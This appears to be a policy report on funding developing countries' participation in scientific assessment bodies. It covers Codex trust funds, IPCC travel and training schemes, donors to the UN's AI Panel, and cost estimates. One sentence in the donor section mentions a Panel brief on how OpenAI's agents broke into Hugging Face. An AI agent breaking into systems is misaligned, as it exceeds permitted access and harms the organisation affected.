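Applying for a grant can also take administrative work. For one negotiating committee in 2026, the United Nations asked each government for an official letter naming two delegates in order of priority. Each delegate then had to register, wait for approval, and upload the pass with a separate request. The organisers extended the deadline to 7 August. A well-run ministry can manage this easily, but one where a single official covers several treaties may send the letter late and lose the grant. Countries that need grants because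 they have few resources can therefore miss out on them.

### The Codex Trust Fund

The longest-running scheme with published totals is in food safety. The Codex Alimentarius Commission sets international food standards under two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO). The agencies announced a $40 million fund to help low- and middle-income countries take part, when more than 120 of the commission's members were in that group. Nicky Lewis reported at the launch that an official evaluation had found severe budget constraints were holding these countries back.

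Between 2004 and 2015 the fund paid for more than 2,300 participants to attend meetings and trained over 1,200 people in Codex procedures, according to Codex Alimentarius' *FAO/WHO Codex Trust Fund*. An even split among 120 countries would have given each fewer than two funded places a year. Codex does much of its work in specialised committees, so most countries could have followed only a small part of it.

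Travel affects some stages of the work more than others. FAO explains that a single country or a working group may draft a standard. Nobody needs to travel if the group works by email, but if it meets in person, the countries that can afford to go write the draft and the others comment on it. Codex uses its regular budget, rather than donor money, to pay the travel costs of developing countries' members on the Executive Committee, which reviews proposals for new standards.

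Members disagreed about what the fund should pay for. According to FAO, some wanted it to cover regional training and strengthen each country's Codex office and the national committees that prepare the country's positions. Others insisted that it pay only for attendance at meetings. Tickets are easy to count and hard to misuse, while a workshop may have no lasting benefit if the trained official changes jobs. But a delegate without a national position has little to contribute at the meeting.

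A final evaluation, carried out between June 2014 and February 2015, was meant to help the agencies and member states decide what to do next (WHO, 2025). In January 2016 they replaced the fund with one meant to help countries build a lasting capacity to take part. The agencies called the first fund a success, but they would have had little reason to change its purpose if paying for attendance had been enough.

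The second Codex Trust Fund ran 43 projects in 62 countries. Codex Alimentarius' *Codex Trust Fund* claims that officials became more aware of Codex, and that low- and middle-income countries then did more in its committees, including proposing new work and presenting national positions. These are better signs of influence than attendance. But the claim comes from the organisation that runs the fund, and it includes no comparison with similar countries that had no project.

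Neither fund's totals show how many countries took part before the money came, or how many continued after it ended. The second fund may soon provide some evidence on whether countries continue. *WHO reveals hit to funding for scientific advice* (Food Safety News, 2025) reports that the fund was under "serious financial constraints" in 2025 and could not carry out its programme as planned. If countries with finished projects keep sending prepared delegates, the effects of the training will have lasted beyond the grants.

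Codex is also an easier case than a scientific assessment because its standards affect trade, which gives a country that exports fish or fruit a commercial reason to prepare for meetings. Few ministries have such a direct interest in the wording of a report on AI. The Codex experience may apply better to negotiations over AI rules than to the UN Panel.

### Does attendance become influence?

Hughes doubts that paying for delegates to attend is enough to give their countries influence. The IPCC had been doing so for many years when she watched a few countries dominate the Busan plenary in 2010. She argues that influence depends on knowing the procedures and the people, which takes years of attendance and work between meetings. A government that sends a different official each time will gain little, even from a generous grant.

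The rule of one ticket per country adds to the problem. In Lima in October 2025, the IPCC held two contact groups (smaller meetings that try to settle a disputed text) at the same time. Kenya said this showed why countries needed two delegates at every session (Templeton, Botchwey and Davenport, 2025, *Summary of the 63rd Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*). Twenty other countries, including Brazil, India, Burundi and Comoros, also asked for two at every session.

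Germany, Belgium and Canada preferred to pay for a second delegate only at sessions where governments approve reports. The UK pointed out that these sessions need more specialist knowledge. South Korea wanted to spend the money on authors and expert meetings instead. Luxembourg and Switzerland mentioned that their delegations had only one person. Switzerland has still been among the most vocal members for years, and one delegate is evidently enough for it because a capable office at home has read the papers.

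Paying for two people to attend approval sessions would add 2.88 million francs over four years, and paying for two at every session would add 4.32 million. The narrower option leaves out the meetings where governments argue over timetables and budgets, and the longest dispute of the current assessment has been about a timetable. Governments postponed the decision on that timetable until the Addis Ababa session of October 2026 at the latest. Whether they settled it there is unconfirmed.

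A cheaper change would be to pay for delegates to stay more nights. Antigua and Barbuda complained in Lima that the Hangzhou session had run far over time and that governments had taken decisions when few delegations were still present. The hardest bargaining often comes late, so a delegate with a fixed return ticket could sit through days of formal statements and miss it. In Addis Ababa, the contact group on the timetable first worked beyond its allotted time on the day before the session was due to end, when delegates produced seven options and cut them to four (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*).

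The 2012 Geneva figures work out at roughly 500 francs per person per day. At that rate, two extra days for 120 delegates would cost about 120,000 francs, a quarter of the cost of a second delegate from each country. Prices have risen, and airlines charge for changed tickets, but the extra days would still be much cheaper.

A delegate from a very small country can follow a technical argument and take a side in it. In Lima, Palau, which has fewer than 20,000 people, and Antigua and Barbuda opposed a volume of guidance on removing carbon dioxide directly from the sea and other waters. Saudi Arabia wanted guidance on every technology that experts recognised. Governments left the volume out, as the two island states wanted, and agreed to hold an expert meeting on the subject instead. Belgium, France, Germany, Austria and Switzerland had also opposed the volume, so the result might well have been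 the same if the island states had said nothing. Grants can bring a delegate with these skills to the meeting, but they can't teach the skills.

### Scholarships, fellowships and paid assistants

The IPCC set up its oldest training scheme, the Scholarship Programme, in 2009, after sharing the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize. The programme supports postgraduate students, and sometimes recent PhDs, from developing countries, especially the least developed. It accepted 90 people in six rounds, 33 of them in the sixth, according to Karin Gustafsson's chapter in De Pryck and Hulme.

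This is a small number for more than ten years' work. Even if all 90 had become authors of the sixth assessment, they would have made up only an eighth of the team. Administration was part of the problem. The programme's trustees were inactive for almost three years after their mandate expired in 2016, and the secretariat had too few staff to manage a larger scheme.

Nobody seems to have shown what the scholars did next. Governments repeatedly asked the IPCC to follow the scholars' progress and involve them more closely in its work, but Gustafsson found no clear sign that these requests had led to changes by 2018. She doesn't say how many scholars later became authors or government delegates. The programme also runs outside the assessments, because the IPCC's mandate doesn't include training, so a scholar can complete a doctorate without seeing how the IPCC writes a chapter.

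IPBES, the biodiversity platform, has training in its mandate. Its fellows join an assessment in a role equal to a lead author's, with a mentor and a yearly workshop on the skills the work requires. Gustafsson thinks the IPCC could learn from this. She gives no numbers for the fellows either, so the case for them rests on the design, which seems good because people learn to weigh conflicting studies by doing it alongside someone experienced. A country with hardly any researchers in a field needs scholarships first, while one with good researchers who have never worked on an assessment would gain more from fellowships.

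The IPCC has since moved closer to the IPBES approach through its Chapter Scientists, early-career researchers who help chapter authors by managing references, preparing figures, checking sources and tracking replies to reviewers. The IPCC first used the title officially in its fifth assessment, completed in 2014. For the sixth, the groups on physical science and on impacts let senior authors recruit their own assistants. These authors often chose people they already knew, who came to work at the senior author's institution in a rich country. The group on cutting emissions advertised for researchers from developing countries, but the work was unpaid and could take up to 30 per cent of their time.

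Every Chapter Scientist on the special report on 1.5 °C of warming, which governments approved in 2018, did enough substantive work to be credited as a contributing author. This is the clearest evidence that any of these schemes led people into more senior roles, but it comes from one report, and many of these assistants may not have come from poor countries. Gustafsson also warns that an assistant whose tasks depend on one powerful professor can easily end up overworked and unable to object.

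For the seventh assessment, the IPCC has partner institutions that pay Chapter Scientists. The International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP), a research institute in Trieste, offers a four-year stipend, equipment, and computing and travel support, according to its *IPCC AR7 Chapter Scientists*. For the special report on cities, an IPCC call for applications offered fully remote contracts through an office at Singapore Management University. Under both schemes, Chapter Scientists normally work from their home institutions, so their experience stays in the country where they live. This doesn't happen when a country's best-known expert works abroad.

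Oddly, the assistants now get paid while the lead authors they assist still volunteer. A lecturer in Dakar with a heavy teaching load might reasonably prefer the assistant's job. IPCC chair Jim Skea has said that the organization has expanded its support for Chapter Scientists and worked to give authors from developing countries better access to scientific literature (IPCC (2026)). Templeton and colleagues report that he described the work on access to literature as a considerable success. But a good assistant and free journals only save a lead author some time, and neither pays the university to release the author from teaching.

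Helping to write an assessment can itself be training. Standring quotes an IPCC organiser who said that taking part may help researchers even if they don't start with the strongest qualifications or publication record. Some co-chairs and support staff choose authors partly for this reason. Much of the help that newcomers then receive comes from networks that women and scientists from poorer countries run for each other without pay. The IPCC benefits from this work but neither recognises nor rewards it.

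All of these schemes train scientists, but in these examples only the Codex funds also trained officials who represent their governments. The IPCC expects delegates to judge sentences about ocean heat content, yet it pays for their travel without preparing them for the work. This gap matters for an AI body because officials who negotiate about AI often have to deal with models that didn't exist when they took the job.

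### Support for the first Global Dialogue on AI

Some support for attending the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments met in Geneva in July 2026, came from outside the UN. The Washington office of the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, created a Global Majority AI Fellowship for civil society experts from the global South. It paid for international travel, local transport and up to three nights in Geneva, according to CADE's *Heinrich Böll Foundation launches fellowship for Global South voices in AI governance* (2026). It also helped fellows register and get accreditation, which can be harder for a small digital rights group than for a ministry.

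Three nights are enough for a two-day meeting but leave little time for anything else. The Dialogue took place alongside ITU's AI summit and another UN forum on digital policy, where many of the same people would have stayed on to talk. Applications closed on 18 May, seven weeks before the opening. In that time the foundation had to choose its fellows, many of whom would then have needed a Swiss visa.

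The fellowship's better feature is its plan to connect Geneva with the second Dialogue in New York in May 2027. Someone who attends both can follow up on conversations and will already know how the meeting works. This may matter more in New York, where the co-chairs have to find common understandings on priorities rather than just summarise a discussion.

The fellowship supported people who might criticise or advise governments, but not governments themselves. Delegations from 163 countries still came to Geneva, so travel was probably not the main difficulty for most ministries. But they had only five days to read the UN Panel's full report, in English or French. Money for a technical adviser, a translation or a briefing beforehand might have helped them more than money for travel.

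### Do online meetings help?

Online meetings remove almost all travel costs and the need for visas. The IPCC's secretariat compared the in-person, online and mixed meetings it had held, and put the travel costs and emissions of the online ones at zero, though it acknowledged that they cost something to run.

When governments discussed the comparison in Lima, few wanted to replace their existing meetings. Kenya, Uganda, Zimbabwe, Algeria, Haiti and Tanzania were among those that cited poor connections and time zones. South Africa's delegate recalled that the online sessions of the last assessment had been "excruciatingly demanding" and said people concentrate better in person. Saudi Arabia objected that the secretariat had ignored how important it is for developing countries to attend in person. Ghana asked whether anyone had analysed how effective online meetings were compared with in-person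 ones. Templeton and colleagues report that the discussion ended without a formal conclusion.

A December session that runs from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Geneva runs from 9 p.m. to 5 a.m. in Fiji. Europeans and Africans can take part during the day, while delegates in the Pacific work through the night and may then go to the office. Diána Ürge-Vorsatz, an IPCC vice-chair, pointed out that this also affects people's health.

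But she also supported mixed meetings, where some people attend in person and others by video. These make it easier to take part for people who have disabilities, look after relatives or prefer not to fly. Sweden's delegate noted that they also let more people from each country join. For a poor country, this might be a cheap alternative to funding a second traveller. One official could sit in the room while two specialists at home read the text and send advice.

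Video links would be much less useful in a huddle, the informal talk in a corner of the room that IPCC chairs use when formal discussion fails. In Lima the chair proposed a huddle to look for a compromise on the timetable, and it briefly seemed to make one possible. People on a video link can't easily join a huddle, and may not know that it is happening.

In December 2026, the IPCC had to resume its Addis Ababa plenary online. Down To Earth reported that the session settled the budget but left the timetable for a meeting in person. Governments can evidently take an unavoidable decision online, and no delegate has to leave early to catch a flight. But the approaching end of the year may also have pushed them to agree, so it's hard to know how much the online format helped.

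The choice is easier for the UN Panel, because 40 people who know each other from in-person meetings can do a lot by video. Members with good internet connections and flexible jobs still have an advantage, and many of them work in rich countries.

### Which barriers remain

| Measure | Barrier that it can remove | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| One funded delegate | Cost of reaching the meeting | Parallel sessions, refused visas, drafts that nobody at home has read |
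| Extra nights | Having to leave before the end | The same |
| Online access | Travel costs and visas | Weak connections, night-time hours, missed private talks |
| Free access to journals | Cost of reading research | Too few local studies, reports mainly in English |
| Scholarships | Shortage of trained researchers, slowly | No experience of assessments |
| IPBES-style fellowships | Inexperience with assessments | Time away from a job |
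| Paid Chapter Scientists | Unpaid work for junior researchers | Unpaid work for senior authors |
| Codex-style national projects | Weak national offices | Staff turnover |

Travel grants and training do little to overcome language barriers. Someone who reads English slowly still has several hundred pages to read. Interpretation, translation and assessing more research in other languages would help, but the body itself would have to decide to do these things, and grants to individuals cannot replace them.

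The other large gap is senior scientists' time. Paying someone to cover lead authors' teaching would directly address this, but none of the schemes does so. Free flights may make the problem worse, because each trip takes a scientist away from paid work for a week. Training may eventually lead to local research on subjects that no one has studied there, but not in time for an assessment due next year.

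Travel grants and training places tend to go to scientists with doctorates from well-known universities and officials in efficient ministries, so they work best for people who already have some advantages. This suggests that a body with a small budget should spend some of it on reaching people who don't apply, not that it should stop offering grants and training.

### Do short visits only lend approval?

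A visitor who flies in for four days and says little may make a meeting look global without changing anything. On this view, the organisers gain more from the trip than the visitor does. Standring makes a related criticism of the IPCC, arguing that diversity can become a box-ticking exercise once an organisation starts to count it. Bolin's early case for inclusion was also mainly about what the IPCC needed, since he argued that global credibility required global representation.

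How far the criticism applies depends on what funded delegates are allowed to do at the meeting. At the IPCC, governments decide by consensus, so a funded delegate from a small country can object to a sentence and hold up the text until someone deals with the objection. Delegates need preparation to use this power well. Their silence also amounts to approval, because the IPCC then says that all governments agreed.

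The Global Dialogue works in nearly the opposite way. Its first co-chairs wrote the summary themselves, so visitors could not block or vote on any sentence in it. Visitors also gave up little by attending, because governments have no part in approving the UN Panel's findings. A fellow who went to Geneva mostly gained contacts, information and a chance to be heard. These can justify paying for three nights in a hotel, as long as nobody presents the attendance list as evidence of consent.

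In a Codex working group, a few countries draft a standard before a large session adopts it. Attending the drafting meeting gives a country more influence than attending the large session. If money is short, an assessment body should pay for people to attend the small drafting meetings, and pay for the same people to return.

It would also help to know which funded delegates take part. Hughes had to attend a plenary and note who spoke, and the IPCC's official meeting reports may not make this easier. At the Lima meeting, Chile, France, Germany and Belgium wanted the reports to name the countries behind each statement. Saudi Arabia objected, and governments put off approving the reports of two earlier sessions.

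## Who would pay, and on what terms?

When the UN General Assembly created the UN Panel in August 2025, it gave the Panel no budget. In resolution 79/325, it asked the Secretary-General to arrange secretariat support "within existing resources and mandates", which in UN practice means that staff take on extra work without extra money. For other costs, it encouraged states, companies, foundations and others to make voluntary, public contributions to the Panel and the Global Dialogue, including travel money for people from developing countries.

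The Assembly attached few other terms. It didn't create a trust fund, limit what one donor may give or bar donations from companies whose products the Panel assesses. An AI company could meet the resolution's terms by buying tickets for delegates it chose and announcing the purchase.

When Guterres presented his 40 candidates to the press on 4 February 2026, Sherwin Bryce-Pease, a South African journalist, reminded him that the UN was talking of running out of cash in July, the month of the first Dialogue, and asked how "a system that has no money" would support the Panel. Guterres replied that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding", because the whole world had an interest in the subject, according to a United Nations transcript. He also expected governments to pay their dues, and when a journalist asked why he thought the United States would, he said, "Obligations are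 obligations." He expected governments to change the UN's financial rules as well.

Even if every government had paid its dues, the Panel would have gained only the time of existing UN staff. The UN's digital technologies office, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO lent people. The Panel's preliminary report names 21 people who supported its work, including two responsible for fundraising and logistics.

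### The first four donors

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists its donors on the last page of its preliminary report. They are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of an American philanthropic group that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up. The secretariat thanks them for "financial and in-kind contributions" and says the Panel could not have done its work without them.

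The list contains no amounts, and it doesn't separate money from help in kind, such as a free meeting hall. Spain's contribution may include the three-day meeting in Madrid, but this isn't clear from the list. The list probably complies with the resolution, because the Assembly asked for public contributions without requiring donors to publish the sums. But readers can't tell whether Germany paid for a few flights or for most of the budget.

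Tucker and colleagues, the Umeå University researchers who criticised the report, also want to know what conditions the donors attached. They find it awkward that a panel which warns about the concentration of AI power depends on three rich governments and a fund "rooted in technology-sector wealth", though they say this is not evidence of capture. All three governments have nationals on the Panel, but so do 34 countries that gave nothing, so nationality is weak evidence of it too. Tech Policy Press, which published their criticism, disclosed that it too has received money from the Omidyar Network. Few foundations seem to pay for work on AI governance, so a panel that avoided every donor with links to the technology industry might struggle to find others.

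### Donors with stakes in AI companies

The dispute sharpened in September, when Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose systems it assesses. According to the headline in Byline Times, a British news outlet, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

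An organisation may acknowledge a conflict of interest that it already knew about and managed, or one that it had missed. Either way, the conflict gives someone a reason to want a particular result, but doesn't show that they got it. The Panel's own record is mixed evidence of donor influence. Four days before the article appeared, the Panel had published its brief on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was unflattering to OpenAI. But a donor could have a subtler influence, on which subjects the Panel studies, and Tucker and colleagues had already complained that the Panel gave too much space to the most advanced AI.

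The Assembly's rules have a gap, because they require disclosures from Panel members but not from donors. The UN should know if a Panel member owned shares in Anthropic, but nobody would have to tell the UN or the public if a donor to the Panel owned the same shares.

Employees of AI companies on the Panel raise the same difficulty, since it is hard to infer bias from a person's interests. On 21 September Joëlle Barral, a Panel member and Google DeepMind executive, told journalists that "investing in fear is not that helpful". She wasn't necessarily defending her company's business. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reported that Maria Ressa, who doesn't work for an AI company, criticised apocalyptic language at the same event.

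Other scientific bodies handle experts' interests in different ways. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and an IPCC committee reviews authors' declarations in confidence. Tucker and colleagues prefer the searchable database. It would also be the easiest approach to extend to donors, who could declare any large holdings in AI companies on the same website.

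### How the IPCC pays for participation

The IPCC has paid for poorer countries to take part for more than three decades, using voluntary contributions to a trust fund. Most of the money pays for people from developing countries and economies in transition to attend meetings, as IPCC (2026) explains in a fundraising paper for the Bangkok plenary. Governments pay nothing to belong. After the United States announced its withdrawal, the IPCC said participation had always been "voluntary, free and open" to members of the UN and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), according to E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*.

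Government delegates account for a small part of the spending. At the standard cost per journey, their travel to two plenaries a year costs 960,000 francs, about one ninth of the 8.8 million the secretariat expected to spend in 2026. Authors probably cost more, since the 2026 budget includes 195 journeys for just two author meetings on the physical science report.

The budget paper for the Lima plenary, IPCC (2025), lists every cash donor since 1989. By June 2025 they had given 177 million francs, not counting some money from Japan and the United States for technical support and publications. The United States had given 53 million, or 30 per cent. The European Union, the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) and Germany had each given between 12 and 13 million.

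Only 26 of the 195 members gave anything in 2024. Six of them belong to the Group of 77 and China: China, the Maldives, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa, and Trinidad and Tobago. Together they gave about 46,000 francs, less than 1 per cent of the year's income. China gave 17,940 francs, enough for four journeys. India and Brazil, two of the most vocal members, don't appear among the cash donors in any year.

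These figures leave out help in kind. China hosted the Hangzhou plenary, Peru hosted the Lima plenary, and China, Malaysia and Pakistan support technical units. Still, the larger developing countries could afford tickets for their own delegates and for those of a few neighbours. A delegate from Togo whose ticket Brazil or India paid for might also feel less obliged to Europe.

### What the American withdrawal did to the fund

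The United States stopped funding the IPCC before it formally withdrew. It gave 1.4 million francs in 2024, 27 per cent of the IPCC's income that year, and had given nothing more by the end of June 2025. Lee, Amiri and Webber (2026) reported for the Associated Press that President Trump's withdrawal order of January 2026 also suspended American support. The order made the halt in funding official and made it less likely that the money would return soon.

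The IPCC received 3.8 million francs in 2025, about 1.5 million less than the year before. The drop almost equals the missing American contribution. The IPCC spent 6.9 million, and its fund's cash fell from 17.8 million to 14.7 million.

The United States had also given nothing in 2017, the first year of Trump's first term, after supplying 45 per cent of the fund's income in 2016. The fund's income still rose slightly. The UK, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland together increased their gifts by 1.4 million francs, partly in pledges for later years, and in 2018 France promised 4.7 million over four years. Other donors did not fill the gap in 2025.

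A fund with a few large donors can evidently suffer as much from the timing of a friendly donor's contributions as from an unfriendly donor's politics. The EU gave 3.1 million francs in 2023 and about 40,000 in 2024, a drop more than twice the size of the whole American contribution. Part of the drop may reflect accounting, because the IPCC often records a multi-year pledge in the year it learns of it.

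The secretariat has worked out what would happen if gifts stayed at 3.8 million francs a year while authors finish the seventh assessment.

| Spending plan | What would change from 2027 | Cash left at the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| As budgeted | Nothing; every meeting stays in person | None; the money runs out by the end of 2028 |
| Significant cuts | Most author meetings go online; translators cover only summaries and glossaries | 3.7 million francs |
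| Severe cuts | Every meeting goes online; no translation at all | 12.5 million francs |

The only plan the IPCC could afford at the current level of voluntary contributions would end funded travel and translation, the two things poorer countries most need from it. Rich countries would lose much less, since their delegates can usually pay for their own flights and read English. A shortfall in a voluntary fund can therefore make a body much less open even if its membership rules stay the same.

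Opinions differ on how serious this is. e-mc2.gr's *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* reports that Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, expects to have enough money to finish the planned reports through 2029, although he sees risks in the worst cases. In June 2026 the Pacific news agency PINA reported that the IPCC had received only 19 per cent of its approved budget for the year. Governments tend to pay late, so this figure overstates the shortfall. In 2025 less than a third of the year's income had arrived by the end of June. If 2026 followed the same pattern, gifts would cover roughly three fifths of the budget.

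Some IPCC authors were more worried than Skea, and warned of a funding crunch in an open letter in November (Berwyn, 2026, *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*). The 2027 budget that governments agreed in December allows the IPCC to spend money but doesn't oblige anyone to provide it.

Bloomberg Government's *Major United Nations Report Faces Budget Woes Amid US Pull Back* (2026) suggests that European countries and China could play bigger roles in the IPCC without the United States. To replace the American contribution on its own, China would have to give about 80 times what it gave in 2024. It could easily afford this, but so far it has preferred to support the IPCC in kind.

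### Four places the money could come from

An AI body could rely on member dues, a voluntary trust fund, foundations or AI companies. The IPCC has depended almost entirely on a voluntary trust fund.

Under a system of **assessed dues**, every member owes a share of the budget. The UN sets these shares mainly by national income, so the poorest states pay a token amount. The climate convention's members all agree on the core budget of its secretariat. Abnett's *Countries agree 10% increase for UN climate budget* reports that nearly 200 countries raised it to 81.5 million euros for 2026 and 2027, with a larger share from China, although the United States was slashing its payments to UN agencies and European governments were facing resistance to climate policies.

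The IPCC's income, by contrast, is shrinking, but agreeing a budget is easier than collecting the money. Trump's order of January 2026 covered the climate convention too. The UN fell into a cash crisis even though its dues are compulsory, and the main penalty for not paying, losing a vote in the General Assembly, hurts small states more than large ones. The United States would also owe the largest share of the cost of an AI panel, which it voted against, and it would probably fight the proposal for as long as it could.

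Governments can set up a **voluntary trust fund** within months, and a state that dislikes the body can decline to give. The drawback is that the fund's income can be unstable, as the IPCC's accounts show. The UNFCCC secretariat, however, has been an unusually steady donor to the IPCC, giving at least 228,000 francs every year since 2011. An organisation that receives dues can pass some of them on, which gives a voluntary fund a small but dependable base. The International Telecommunication Union, which already lends the UN Panel staff, could perhaps do the same for AI.

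**Foundations** can decide faster than governments and can pay for people governments would rather not send, as the Heinrich Böll Foundation did when it took civil society experts to Geneva. The IPCC has hardly used them. Together, the foundations on its list have given less than 100,000 francs since 1989, slightly more than 0.05% of all contributions.

Another climate fund, by contrast, gets most of its money from foundations. UNFCCC's *Trust Fund for Supplementary Activities* (2026) lists 31.5 million dollars in gifts for the first half of 2026. Bloomberg Philanthropies gave 12.1 million, nearly twice as much as Germany, the largest government donor. Together with the Wellcome Trust and two smaller foundations, it gave 59 per cent of the total. If Bloomberg stopped giving, the fund would lose more than a third of its income. Foundations that fund AI work also tend to have founders who made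 their money in technology, so checking their investments matters more than it does for climate.

**AI companies** have the most money and the most obvious interest in what an assessment finds. No company appears on the IPCC's list of donors in 36 years, and the IPCC would probably have drawn criticism if an oil company had paid for its authors' flights. A company can also stop giving after an unwelcome report, or give generously just before a report is due.

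A levy would be better than gifts because a company couldn't withdraw it. The European Medicines Agency, for example, gets most of its income from fees that drug companies must pay, and it still refuses some of their products. The UN can't tax companies, though. National governments would have to collect an AI levy and pass it on, and most of the companies worth charging are American or Chinese. The US government opposes the Panel, so an American levy is very unlikely at present. A coalition of willing countries could charge companies for access to its members' markets, but this would need new laws and take years.

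| Source | Stability | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed dues | Good, if large members pay | Strong, because members owe the money whatever the findings | Slow; all members must agree |
| Voluntary trust fund | Poor without many donors | Fair, if no donor dominates | Months |
| Foundations | Lasts as long as each grant | Depends on their investments | Weeks or months |
| Gifts from AI companies | Poor | Weak | Weeks or months |
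| Levy on AI companies | Good, once laws exist | Fair to strong | Years |

Dues are best spent on secretariat staff and delegates' tickets, because a body has to pay for these every year and Burundi's attendance shouldn't depend on how much donors give that year. Training can start small and grow, so a trust fund or a foundation can support it with less risk. Until governments are willing to pay dues for an AI panel, a trust fund that several governments pay into is probably the most realistic option. It would also improve on the present arrangement, in which donors help the Panel's secretariat directly and nobody publishes what they give.

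### Would the Global Fund for AI cover it?

UN officials and advisers have also discussed a much larger fund. The expert body that recommended the Panel in 2024 proposed a global fund for AI to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries by helping developers in poorer ones get computing power, data and testing tools. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) discusses a version that the UN would facilitate as part of a wider plan for countries to pool data, capital, computing power, energy and talent.

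These are all things that people need to build AI. Someone could stretch "talent" to include training scientists for an assessment, but plane tickets for delegates and substitutes for lecturers' classes don't fit the fund's purpose. As proposed, the fund would not pay for participation unless its founders added a budget line for it.

Adding a budget line for participation would cost the fund very little. If the fund raised 300 million dollars, less than half of 1 per cent of that would pay for a delegate from every developing country to attend two meetings a year. But participation could easily lose out to other spending in a fund of that size, because ministers who want data centres are unlikely to put much effort into defending a travel budget. The money would also depend on a far more ambitious appeal succeeding. It would be safer to run a small participation fund now and let the larger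 fund contribute later.

### What participation would cost

The cost of bringing government delegates to meetings is

countries × meetings a year × cost per trip.

Sending one person from each of the 134 members of the Group of 77 and China to two meetings a year would cost 1.34 million dollars, assuming 5,000 dollars a trip. The IPCC's planning figure is 4,000 Swiss francs a trip, which was almost exactly 5,000 dollars at the exchange rate of late 2025. The IPCC also sets aside 17 per cent of travel costs as a contingency, which would raise the cost to 4,680 francs a trip and the yearly total to about 1.25 million francs.

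This figure is a little too high, because the group includes countries such as Saudi Arabia and Singapore that don't need help, and some of the others won't send anyone. But delegates are only part of the cost, so the next table adds the other items for an AI panel the size of the UN's. The travel costs are based on two meetings a year for the 19 Panel members from the group and for five outside experts from developing countries in each of the seven working groups. The sums for teaching cover and training are guesses. The administration charge is what the IPCC's fund pays WMO each year.

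| Item | Calculation | Francs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Government delegates | 134 × 2 × 4,680 | 1,254,000 |
| Travel for experts | 54 × 2 × 4,680 | 505,000 |
| Payments to universities to cover experts' teaching | 54 × 10,000 | 540,000 |
| Training places | 30 × 20,000 | 600,000 |
| Administration | Flat charge | 300,000 |
| **Total** | | **3,199,000** |

Full participation would cost about 3.2 million francs a year. This is less than half of what the IPCC spent in 2025, though nearly as much as it received. The IPCC had 26 donor countries in 2024. If the same number split the bill equally, each would pay about 123,000 francs. The UK gave the IPCC slightly more than that in 2024 and Switzerland slightly less.

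The table leaves out translation, which could be expensive. For 2026 the IPCC added about 612,000 francs to its budget for editing texts in five languages. The UN Panel's reports are much shorter, but the Panel would need a budget line for translation if it wanted to publish more than the summary in all six official languages.

Paying for a second delegate from every country would cost another 1.25 million francs, which could instead support about 65 more experts, with two trips and teaching cover for each. The experts look like much better value for a panel whose reports governments don't approve. The choice would be harder for an IPCC-style body, because governments would be negotiating the text.

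Paying experts for their time is the cheapest serious improvement in the table, and costs about the same as their flights. The 10,000 francs is a guess, but even at twice that figure the whole programme would cost less than 4 million francs.

### Terms for the donors

The simplest safeguard is to publish how much each donor gives. The IPCC publishes each donor's contribution for every year since 2010, to the franc, and the UNFCCC publishes contributions to the dollar. The UN could do this now for the Panel's four donors, and state what each gift paid for and any conditions attached. For foundations and wealthy individuals, it should also publish their large holdings in AI companies.

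A cap would stop one donor from dominating, but it has a price. Suppose no donor may supply more than a share c of a fund's income. If all the others together give S, the most that one donor can give is

c × S ÷ (1 − c).

In 2024 the IPCC's other donors gave 3.84 million francs. Under a cap of 20 per cent of the total, the United States could have given only 0.96 million, and the IPCC would have had to refuse about 480,000, the amount it budgets for delegates' travel to one plenary. A better rule would let the fund accept the excess but hold it in reserve for later years. That reserve would have replaced a third of the American gift when it stopped in 2025. The IPCC could lose its largest donor and keep working because it began 2025 with reserves worth more than two years' spending, which a new AI body would not have.

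Tucker and colleagues want the UN to pool contributions or ring-fence them, so that nobody can link one government's money to a particular piece of the Panel's work. This makes sense for the science, but a strict ban on earmarking would lose some useful money. Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and the United States earmarked gifts worth 904,508 francs for a technical support unit in Malaysia, which puts IPCC staff in a developing country. Donors may also give more if they can choose the purpose. A reasonable compromise would let them choose broad purposes, such as travel from the Pacific islands, but never a subject, a report or a named person.

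Donors should have no part in choosing who travels either. A government that picks the delegates it pays for will tend to pick those it agrees with, and even a fair choice would leave the delegates open to suspicion. The IPCC avoids this with delegates because their own governments name them. An AI body can avoid it with experts by choosing them first and then checking who needs money. Fellowships are harder, because somebody has to choose between applicants. A committee of scientists could choose fellows using published criteria, and learn who funds the places only afterwards.

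Tucker and colleagues also propose a firewall between the Panel's scientists and its secretariat, which works from a UN office that has its own policy role and raises the Panel's money. One such barrier already exists, since the three United Nations University editors who help with drafting take instructions on content from the Panel, not the office. A separate body could receive the gifts and pay for the travel. It might be a small board with equal numbers of members from donor and recipient countries, like the committee that runs the ozone treaty's fund.

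The Assembly has already invited voluntary gifts and left the details open, so the UN would not need a new resolution to publish the amounts, set up a pooled fund or write rules for choosing who travels. Governments would have to decide on any dues, and their next obvious chance is the review in September 2027.
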